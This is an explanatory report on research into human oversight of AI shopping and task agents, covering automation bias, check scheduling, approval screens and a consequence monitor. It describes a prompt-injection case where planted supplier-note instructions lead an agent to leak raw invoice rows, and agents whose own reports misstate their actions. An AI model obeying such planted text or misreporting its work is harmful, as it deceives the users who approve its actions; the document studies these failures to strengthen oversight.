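*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experiments and compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.39. A standard deviation measures how widely scores typically spread, and researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

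Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments measured the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage, so they may have missed errors.

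The tasks in the study by He and colleagues fit the pattern from 2024. The agent handled alarms and flights well without help, and people mostly made those results worse. It handled the currency exchange and the trip to Japan badly, and people improved those results a little.

These averages are not a good argument against confirming purchases, though. They typically weight every task equally, but one mistaken transfer can do more harm than a hundred mistaken alarms. People who can only approve or refuse a plan also can't damage a good one by editing it. That restriction would have stopped participants from removing a detail from the alarm plan, but also from splitting a step in the currency plan.

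AutoAnalysis also found better results in studies where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Those studies may have differed from the rest in other ways, but dividing the work suits shopping well. An agent can compare 200 flights, and the traveller can check the date, which she knows better than the agent does.

### Doctors given deliberately wrong advice

Experiments with planted errors provide stronger evidence, because the researchers know which outputs are wrong and randomly assign who sees them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors,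 the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% of cases with planted errors.

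Wrong recommendations probably lowered scores by more than 14 points on the cases where they appeared. The score covers all six cases, so if the three sound recommendations worked equally well in both groups, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. Also, only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical digest. Both groups had access to AI, so the comparison doesn't show that it made these doctors worse than they would have been without it.

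*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a follow-up trial of a remedy. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training judged six cases with advice from a newer ChatGPT model, again with three planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, plus an accuracy score and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. Three AI models from different families supplied the scores that determined the lights. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

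The true benefit could therefore be small, and the trial can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the general accuracy figure. Still, the lights gave doctors an assessment that did not come from the source of the error, which the extra approvers at Citibank lacked. If the other models had made the same mistake, a green light would presumably have made it more convincing.

Extra information, such as a citation, can backfire. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), AI assistance raised the accuracy of 46 doctors from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the AI cited a source that seemed to support its answer, the doctors resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92% without such a source. The doctors judged for themselves whether a source supported the answer, so some may have rated it as supportive because they already agreed.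 These results don't settle what an approval screen should show.

### Following advice and approving an action

A doctor who receives advice still has to write down a diagnosis, but a traveller asked for approval only has to press a button, because her agent has already chosen the flight, date and price. She may never form an answer of her own that could conflict with the agent's.

She also has to judge whether the agent should be taking the action at all, as well as whether it has done it correctly. Ibrahim and colleagues count delegating something inappropriate as a form of overreliance, and *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who used a general-purpose agent, makes a similar point about sending an email or changing a file. For example, a traveller might check every detail of a flight but forget that she hasn't yet decided to go.

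In other ways, approving a booking is easier than checking a diagnosis, because a traveller who doubts a booking can simply refuse it, while a doctor who doubts a diagnosis must find a better one. The option to refuse seems to have helped people in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of web pages designed to trick users, for example with hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the tricks when they were supervising an agent. They often stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. But they also focused on the agent's chosen path and paid less attention to the rest of the page, and some missed actions while switching between the agent's written plan and the live screen.

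The doctors' results therefore can't be converted into an error rate for purchase approvals. The approval button makes it easier to accept a mistake, but the shopper has the advantage of knowing what she wanted. A direct test would show everyone the same wrong flight, presented to half of them as a recommendation they could book themselves and to the other half as a booking to approve. None of these studies made that comparison.

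Forced thinking is also harder to apply to approvals, because a traveller can't commit to a flight before she has seen what is available, though she can commit to a date. An app could ask her to enter the date again before it shows the agent's choice, and a simple program could compare the two. If she typed May and the agent had picked June, the program would detect the mismatch even if she missed it.

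For a $400 ticket, the extra question is probably worth ten seconds of her time. If 2% of bookings are wrong and the question raises the share of errors caught from 50% to 70%, it saves an average of $1.60 per booking.

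## When to ask during a task of many steps

A well-designed question can still come too late. If an agent picks the wrong month at the start of a booking and the traveller first sees the mistake on the payment screen, she can still refuse to pay, but the agent has to find the flight, seat and hotel again. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding when an agent should stop for a check in order to finish a task correctly in the least time. The method suits filling a shopping cart, but it needs an important change before it can handle a payment.

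### How people look for an agent's mistake

The researchers first watched eight people use three existing agents, including ChatGPT agent, for tasks such as booking a hotel in New York and filling a grocery cart with pizza ingredients for under $20. In four of the five tasks, participants checked the result only after the agent had finished.

The most frequent error was a mismatch between what the agent listed and what it did. In one case, the agent listed 4 July as the start date it had clicked, but the screenshot showed 9 July. In the grocery task, the agent reported adding items that were missing from the final cart. A user who read only the agent's account would have approved both.

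Participants handled errors in much the same way across tasks. They compared the final screen with what they had wanted (confirmation). If it was wrong, they went through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first bad one (diagnosis), told the agent how to fix it (correction), and waited while it repeated everything from there (redo). Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one also said they would rather do the job themselves than check every step.

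Zhou and colleagues' model assumes that each result is clearly right or wrong. It leaves out cases that are hard to call errors, such as an agent choosing a hotel that costs slightly more but is closer to public transport.

### A formula for the next check

The model assigns each step a probability of success. It also uses four durations: how long the user takes to confirm that all is well, to inspect one earlier step, and to explain a correction, and how long the agent takes to redo a step. Once a step fails, the model treats every later step as wrong until the user finds the error.

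Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the agent will next stop after step j. The expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = C + S·B(j) + Σ F(m)·[D(m) + K + R(m) + B(m − 1)]

where the sum runs over each step m from i + 1 to j.

C is the time the user spends on the check, whether or not anything is wrong. S is the chance that every step since the last check succeeded, which is the product of each step's chance of success. The task then continues from step j, and B(j) is the expected time to finish it under the best schedule.

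The sum covers the cases where a step failed. F(m) is the chance that step m was the first to fail. The user inspects steps i + 1 to m, which takes D(m), and spends K explaining the correction. The agent takes R(m) to redo steps m to j. The user knows that the steps up to m − 1 are right, so the rest of the task takes B(m − 1).

B is the smallest value of T over all possible next checks, so the formula is recursive. The algorithm therefore starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards. It can leave out K because the user has to explain every correction eventually, whatever the schedule.

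Suppose the last step succeeds 85% of the time, and checking, inspecting and redoing it each take one unit of time. In the 15% of cases where it fails, the user inspects the step, the agent redoes it, and the process returns to the check. The expected time from the first check is T = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + T), which gives a T of about 1.5 units.

### Five steps, two of them unreliable

In the paper's example, an agent takes five steps with success chances of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and all the times equal 1. The agent gets all five steps right about 32% of the time.

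The best schedule has checks after steps 2 and 5. (The paper lists the next check as 2 from position 1, 3 from position 2 and 5 from position 3. This matches the formula if a position means the next step to run, in which case the check after step 3 happens only when the agent has to restart from step 2.) By the formula, checking and repairs take about 7.5 units of time, compared with 9.0 for a check after every step and 9.7 for a single check at the end. These totals exclude the agent's first run, which takes the same time in each case.

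The first check comes right after the two unreliable steps because the agent has gone wrong by then in 51% of runs, and the user catches the error before the agent builds three more steps on it. If she checked after step 1, the equally unreliable step 2 would still be to come. The last three steps all succeed 65% of the time, and an error among them wastes little work, so another check there would take more time than it saved.

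A longer simulation shows the same effect more clearly. Zhou and colleagues gave four steps in the middle of a 16-step task a 75% chance of success and the others 90% or 95%, and the algorithm placed its checks more densely among the four. When all 16 steps were equally reliable, it placed a check after nearly every step at success rates of 70% or below. At 99%, it placed only one check, at the end.

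A developer who doesn't know exactly where an agent tends to fail could still get much of the benefit. The researchers also simulated schedules that placed checks at random, and the best of these took only slightly longer than the model's schedule with the same number of checks. Those simulations gave every step the same chance of success, though, so placement probably matters more when a few steps cause most of the errors.

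### Shopping, image editing and a cooking game

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule with 48 people from a university community. Each participant supervised a simulated agent in three kinds of task, doing each kind once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. The agent made its error at the same stage both times, but the content differed. For example, one shopping task involved office supplies and the other involved fitness items. A seventh trial contained no error, so that participants couldn't be sure of finding one.

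| Task | Steps | Assumed success rate per step | Time saved by intermediate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 17.4% (48 seconds) |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 7.5% (17 seconds) |
| Cooking game | 16 | 93% | 15.6% (49 seconds) |
| All three | 8 to 16 | | 13.54% (36 seconds) |

In the shopping task, the agent searched for each item on a list, looked for the cheapest offer and added it to the cart. Its error was that it failed to replace an out-of-stock item. Average completion time fell from about 273 seconds to 225. The task ended with a full cart, without a purchase.

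Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred intermediate checks, seven preferred a single check at the end, and two had no preference. Most didn't find the extra checks disruptive. One participant wanted only a final check for trivial jobs like adding groceries to a cart, but the agents often failed at that job. How simple a task seems to people may therefore be a poor guide to how often an agent should ask.

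The time saved depended heavily on when the agent made its error. Intermediate checks cut completion time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle. When it came late, the checks made the task 4.5% longer. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so the checks had more to catch than they would with a reliable agent. An agent that got 99% of steps right would complete an eight-step shopping task correctly 92% of the time, and stopping it halfway would usually just cause a delay.

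The figures also rest on the assumption that the user watches and waits. On average, the agent's work took up 78% of the completion time, and the participant's confirming or diagnosing took up the other 22%. Someone who cooks dinner while her agent shops may prefer one interruption to three, even if the cart is ready a minute later. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites older research that measured how long people take to recover from a badly timed interruption, but its formula doesn't include that recovery time.

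### Errors that people miss and errors that agents fix

In the model, a user who looks at a wrong result recognises it as wrong. The studies of doctors, testers and shoppers in earlier sections make this assumption hard to believe, and Zhou and colleagues report how long their participants took but not what share of errors they missed. Users can review faster without missing fewer errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which reports three user studies, people missed small errors with large effects when they reviewed an agent's steps in a wordy display. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

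One error doesn't always spoil the rest of a task. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examines cases in which agents recover from their own mistakes and treats the timing of help as a separate decision. If an agent puts a shoe of the wrong size in the cart, it may notice the mistake when it reads the order summary, and an earlier question would have wasted the user's time. Waiting is reasonable while the shoe is only in the cart, but noticing the mistake after the agent has paid does much less good.

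### When the last step can't be redone

The formula treats an error as lost time. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake can also cost money, such as the fee for changing a wrong flight, and they suggest extending the redo term to include such costs. An irreversible payment is harder to account for this way, because redoing it means paying a second time.

Whether a purchase can be reversed depends on the seller's terms. A plane ticket purchase, for example, may become irreversible once the refund window closes. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes software for undoing an agent's actions, counts a completed financial settlement as irreversible. It distinguishes such actions from those that a later action can remedy. For example, a cancellation message can follow a mistaken notice. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that even an action that can be remedied may do serious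 harm in the meantime.

Suppose step 5 in the example is a payment, and each wrong payment adds a loss of L, measured in the same units as the time for a check. Under the original schedule, the user verifies steps 1 and 2, and the agent then completes the order and pays. It pays for a wrong order 35% of the time, and the user finds out only at the check after step 5. The formula adds a check after step 4 once L exceeds about 1.3, or about 26 cents at the earlier examples' price of 20 cents per check.

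The threshold is so low because this agent is unreliable. If each of the five steps succeeded 99% of the time, a check before the payment would be worthwhile for losses above about $4.50, or roughly twice that if the user caught only half of the errors. Without the loss term, the model's schedule for such an agent would include only one check, after the payment.

A check after step 4 still misses mistakes in step 5, such as a wrong delivery address, which occur 15% of the time. Splitting step 5 in two lets the user catch them. The agent prepares the complete order, the user checks it, and then the agent presses the button. The last two schedules in the table work this way. All the figures assume that the user recognises every error, and the figures for the last two schedules also assume that pressing the button never fails.

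| Checks | Expected time for checks and repairs | Chance that the first payment is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only after paying | 9.7 | 68% |
| After step 2 and after paying | 7.5 | 35% |
| After steps 2 and 4 and after paying | 8.0 | 15% |
| Only just before paying | 9.7 | 0% |
| After step 2 and just before paying | 7.5 | 0% |

The early check saves about two units of time no matter when the last check happens. But only a check of the complete order just before payment brings the risk to zero.

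This is a good reason to fix the final check by rule and leave the others to the formula. Zhou and colleagues propose studying mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of this kind, in which the agent asks a person if its chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds its spending limit. An agent that is 99.9% sure of a purchase therefore still has to ask if nobody can undo it.

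Users may want something similar. In *Assistant or Actor?*, students seemed to demand confirmation when an action was irreversible or visible to others, but not when it was only high-stakes. The tasks differed in several ways at once, so the study can't show which difference mattered.

### Can checking the cart replace the final check?

The study by Zhou and colleagues doesn't test this, because participants in both conditions saw the finished cart before the task ended. It compared a final check alone with a final check plus earlier ones, and had no condition with only the earlier checks.

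Suppose that in 100 orders, 20 carts contain a wrong item and another five orders go wrong later, when the agent enters the address or picks a delivery date. The shopper catches half of the errors in whatever she checks. If she checks only the cart, she pays for 15 wrong orders, ten with a wrong item and all five with a later error. If she checks only the final order, she pays for 12 or 13.

With both checks, the number of wrong orders could fall to seven or eight, because she sees each cart error twice. This assumes that her second look is independent of her first, as *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) does in its model of several rounds of checking. That assumption failed for Citibank's three approvers, and it is even more doubtful when the same person checks the same cart twice. In the worst case, her second look at the items catches nothing new, so she still pays for 12 or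 13 wrong orders and the cart check has only saved some rework.

An extra confirmation before the final one could even do harm. A shopper who has already approved the cart may assume that the final screen contains nothing new, and each additional prompt may reduce her attention to the next. None of these studies measured either effect in purchases.

The best argument for relying on the cart check is that people may do it better than the final check. In the experiment, the average confirmation took 38% less time with intermediate checks, because participants only had to review the latest steps. If a short, fresh list helped the shopper catch more than about 63% of the wrong items, checking the cart alone would prevent more bad purchases than checking the final order alone at a 50% catch rate. But she still couldn't catch the five later errors, which may include the expensive ones, such as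 a holiday booked for the wrong week.

An earlier approval can safely replace the final one if it covers the complete order, including delivery and the total price, and if software blocks the payment when anything changes afterwards. AP2's closed mandates do this by tying the user's approval to one version of the cart. A shopper could then approve her groceries at noon and let the agent pay at six. The agent would contact her again only if the shop had replaced an item or raised the price.

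## What an approval screen should show

Hossain and colleagues show how a harmless-looking request can break a user's rule. In their example, a company asks its agent to check supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the external auditor. Instructions planted in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

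Nothing in the request itself is wrong. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and a file with that name could well hold totals. The breach comes from what the agent put into the file several steps earlier, combined with a restriction the user stated at the start. A reviewer who sees only the last step can't detect it. The paper calls this a cumulative violation, as distinct from a local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, which a reviewer can detect from the request alone.

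Purchases can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the traveller tells her agent to keep a trip under $1,000 and approves a $700 hotel. The agent then asks her to approve a $400 flight. The flight may be a good one, but it would bring the trip to $1,100, and if the screen shows only the flight, she has to work out the total herself.

### Four screens for the same request

Hossain and colleagues compared four approval screens:

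- The short description stated briefly what the agent wanted to do.
- The exact details added the specifics of the action, such as the file and the recipient.
- The full log added the user's original limits and everything the agent had done, in time order.
- The consequence screen contained the same facts as the full log but organised them around what approval would cause.

An approval screen can show the exact details of an action and still not show its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a command that runs a file called setup.py. The command looks routine and the prompt shows it in full, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

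In the invoice example, the consequence screen quotes the user's restriction at the top. Below that, it shows the file's history next to the exact transfer awaiting approval. The sentence "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" appears directly above the buttons, followed by a statement that the auditor would receive the attachment. The reviewer can open the two log entries that support these statements. The screen doesn't call the transfer a violation, because that would have given people an answer that the full log doesn't contain.

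### The results of 960 decisions

The study had 80 participants, 20 for each screen. Each participant made 12 decisions about requests involving email and calendars, cloud documents or procurement. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
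| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence screen | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the short description. However, decisions took more than twice as long, and participants found the work much more demanding. Legitimate approvals also fell slightly, so some of the extra caution was misplaced.

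The benefit of reorganising the facts is less clear. After adjusting for differences between tasks and participants, the researchers estimated that the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the full log. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the layout may have made no difference to safety. The evidence that it saved time is a little better, with an estimated saving of 5.4 seconds and an interval of 0.1 to 11.0.

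The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, and a bad approval had no consequences for them. The researchers didn't preregister their analysis, meaning they didn't publicly commit to a method before collecting the data, and they describe the results as exploratory. With only 20 people per screen, a few careless reviewers could noticeably change a result.

The consequence screen did no better than the full log on violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with each. If an agent copies invoice rows into a spreadsheet, uses it to write a report and then attaches the report to an email, one sentence may be too short to explain how the steps connect. Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step account for these cases.

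### When unsafe requests are rare

An agent that is usually right may go weeks without making an error its user needs to catch. The user may then stop reading what they approve, as Anthropic's testers seemed to do during long sessions. Hossain and colleagues expect such habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

Even a user who keeps reading has good reason to approve more requests when unsafe ones are rare. With the consequence screen, participants refused 91 unsafe requests and 17 legitimate ones, so 84% of their refusals were correct. If only 2% of requests were unsafe, the same refusal rates would produce about 15 correct refusals and 139 mistaken ones in every 1,000 requests. A user who learns that nine in ten of her refusals were mistaken will want stronger evidence before refusing again, and will then miss more of the subtle errors.

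The unsafe approval rate would therefore probably be higher than 24.2% in ordinary use. The advantage of the fuller screens might also shrink, because people could learn to skip a consequence statement they have seen hundreds of times. The researchers recommend varying the share of unsafe requests in future studies to show how quickly detection declines.

### The software that supplies the facts

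In the experiment, the consequence statements were always correct. A real product needs software to work out the consequences, so Hossain and colleagues built a monitor to do this and tested it separately, without human reviewers.

The monitor records the agent's actions and their effects, and ignores the agent's own account of them. When the agent creates a file, the monitor links it to everything the agent used to make it. It then compares the proposed action with the user's limits and classifies it as allowed, a violation or unknown.

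The monitor detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), missed seven and classified six as unknown. It raised false alarms for five of 120 harmless actions and classified two as unknown. The 120 violations consisted of five versions of each of 24 scenarios, so they were less varied than 120 separate scenarios would have been.

The monitor's detection rate for cumulative violations fell from 86% to 64% when part of the record was missing. This matters for shopping because an agent may use a shop, an email service and a payment company that don't share their records. When the monitor didn't compare actions with the user's own limits, the rate fell to 37.5% and false alarms rose.

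The researchers also let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. For one of the two agents tested, this cut runs with an unsafe effect from 52 to 6 out of 120. Completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100. The monitor prevented about 88% of the unsafe effects, while people using the consequence screen refused about 76% of unsafe requests. The cases differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that software should block a violation it has already identified rather than leave it to a tired reviewer.

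Hossain and colleagues propose that software handle the clear cases and send the unknown ones to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing. For the $1,100 trip, the agent could ask the traveller whether she wants to raise her limit, instead of asking her to approve a flight and relying on her to remember the hotel. A person is also better able to judge whether a hotel is "near enough" to the conference.

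A mistaken consequence statement could itself cause automation bias. If the monitor wrongly reports that a file contains only totals, the reviewer has less reason to check it. The researchers say the next study should include wrong statements and measure how often people catch them.

### Overseeing an agent on manipulative web pages

A shop may design its page to mislead the buyer. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* tested 22 people on 16 tasks, each on a website with one manipulative feature. Each person did eight tasks alone and eight while watching a recording of OpenAI's Operator. They could let the recording continue, which counted as approval, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

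| Manipulative feature | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing |
|---|---|---|
| Extra item added to the cart | 70% | 100% |
| Pre-ticked box for sharing data | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded consent box | 45% | 82% |
| Data-sharing clause deep in the terms | 20% | 33% |
| Unnecessary demand to create an account | 40% | 25% |

The researchers report better results in 14 tasks, but their results table shows an improvement in only ten. In four others, everyone avoided the trick in both conditions, and in the remaining two, people did worse when overseeing. Each percentage is based on about 11 people, so small differences mean little.

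The agent may also account for some of this success. In an earlier part of the study, Operator avoided the trick or stopped to ask the user in all 16 tasks. People who then watched it leave an extra item out of a cart didn't have to notice the item themselves. Weaker agents were less helpful. Claude 3.7, for example, identified a duplicate item in the cart but went to the checkout anyway.

Participants' attention narrowed to the agent's choice. One said that the agent had clicked on a product and "I did not even see other ones". Another accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags, then returned to the website and realised they might be too small. An approval screen that shows only the chosen product would make this worse by hiding the alternatives.

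Thirteen of the 22 participants had to guess why the agent had made a choice, and some assumed it had picked the cheapest product. One asked for the top three options so that she could choose. Choosing among three takes longer than approving a single product, but it lets her compare prices and sizes.

### Faster checking and false confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* shows why an approval screen should get its information from the shop. In the first of its three studies, a participant used Microsoft's Magentic-UI agent to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. According to the agent's log, it had put all three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two of them.

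The second study compared three ways of summarising an agent's finished work. People identified 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited summary, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, but an agent can still carry out a step of a sensible plan badly.

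For the third study, the researchers combined the best features into a new display. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the evidence. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged eight results, four with the new display and four with the ordinary log. Half of the results were wrong.

When participants identified a wrong result, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the log. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the log, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reported averages imply that people accepted 11 of 24 wrong results with each display, so the small gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer correct results.

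With the new display, participants' confidence rose most when they were wrong. Those who accepted a wrong result had an average confidence of 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the log. The size of this increase is very uncertain because there were so few participants, but the result is worrying for a display meant to help people find errors.

The green ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers added them by hand but relied on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. The consequence screen avoids this problem by using the monitor's record, and users' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with it than with the full log. But the consequence screen also contained no wrong statements, so the two studies don't show which layout would be safer in a real product.

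### A checkout screen for the $400 flight

The following design applies these findings to the traveller's booking, though nobody has tested this exact screen. Her agent has picked June instead of May and is about to exceed her budget.

| Field | What she sees | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Her request | "Direct flight from Boston to Denver on 12 May with a checked bag. Keep the trip under $1,000." | Her original message |
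| The order | One adult, direct, Boston to Denver, Saturday 12 June, 9:15 am | The airline |
| Differences | You asked for 12 May. This flight is on 12 June. | A program that compares dates |
| Price | $400, including $35 for a window seat | The airline |
| Effect on the trip | Total with hotel: $1,100. Your limit: $1,000. | A record of approved purchases |
| Cancellation | Full refund until 3:40 pm tomorrow, then travel credit | The airline's terms |
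| The agent's choices | Cheapest direct flight that day. Added a window seat. | The agent, with a link to the search results |
| Not confirmed | Whether the fare includes a checked bag | A check for missing information |
| Buttons | "Pay $400", "Change", "Don't buy" | The approval app |

The approval screen should show the user's request in her own words. If the agent misunderstood the month, its summary might read "flight to Denver in June", which would match the wrong order and make the mistake harder to notice.

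The order details on the screen should come directly from the airline, because the agent may report something other than what is in the cart. The screen should also show the day of the week, to help the traveler catch a wrong date. A traveler who has forgotten the date of her meeting probably still knows that it isn't on a Saturday.

**Differences** from the traveller's request should appear next to the order. If a program can tell that the date is wrong, the app should normally send the agent back to search again before asking the traveller. If every flight on 12 May is full, the app should tell her so she can decide whether another date would do. The app shouldn't show a green tick when the program finds no differences, because the program can compare dates and amounts but can't tell whether she would like the hotel.

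The approval screen should give the price as the full amount that will leave the user's account, which the last warning on Citibank's payment screen didn't show. A window seat the user didn't ask for needs its own line, because the agent may have added it by leaving a box ticked.

**The effect on the trip** shows what approval would do to her budget. For a subscription, this field should show the yearly cost.

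An approval screen should state the cancellation terms in words and give the deadline. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a handbook, recommends green, yellow and red signals for how easily someone can undo an action. Colors are quick to read, but a user could think a green signal means "this is the right flight" when it only means "you can cancel this flight". The app should also save a copy of the screen, because the software practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues wanted to be able to work out afterwards what had happened.

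The screen should explain the agent's choices briefly and in a way that is easy to check. "Cheapest direct flight that day" is more useful than a paragraph about how carefully the agent searched. The handbook suggests putting the agent's reasoning in an expandable panel, which keeps it out of the main view. This is a good idea because a plausible explanation can make a wrong result more convincing. Showing one or two alternatives, such as a 6 am flight for $360, would let the user see what she is giving up.

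**Not confirmed** is for information the agent couldn't find. The app should work from a fixed list of questions for each kind of purchase and show the ones without an answer. The shopper whose walking shoes arrived after her holiday might have noticed "Delivery date: not confirmed".

**The buttons** should make it easy to correct the order. Several participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted an option besides accepting or rejecting the agent's proposal. A "Change" button would let the traveller enter the right month without starting again, and the app would then show her the new order for approval. Pressing "Pay $400" should approve only the order on the screen, as with AP2's closed mandates. If she doesn't respond, the agent should wait, even if the fare might rise.

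An email that could commit her to something needs a different screen that shows the recipient, the full message and any attachments. In *Assistant or Actor?*, nearly all the students were dissatisfied when the agent sent an email without showing it to them first. A preview of the attachment would also help, since even the first few rows of report.csv might have shown that it contained individual invoices.

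The full checkout screen would be excessive for many purchases. Suppose that 2% of purchases are wrong, a mistaken refusal costs $10, and the 16 seconds a user needs for a short description are worth 20 cents. At the rates in Hossain and colleagues' study, replacing the short description with the consequence screen would cost about 78 cents more per purchase, mostly because people would refuse correct orders more often. It would prevent about six more errors per 1,000 purchases, so it would be worthwhile when an error costs more than about $126. An error on the flight would easily cost more than that. For a $15 phone charger, the product, shop, total price and return deadline are probably enough.
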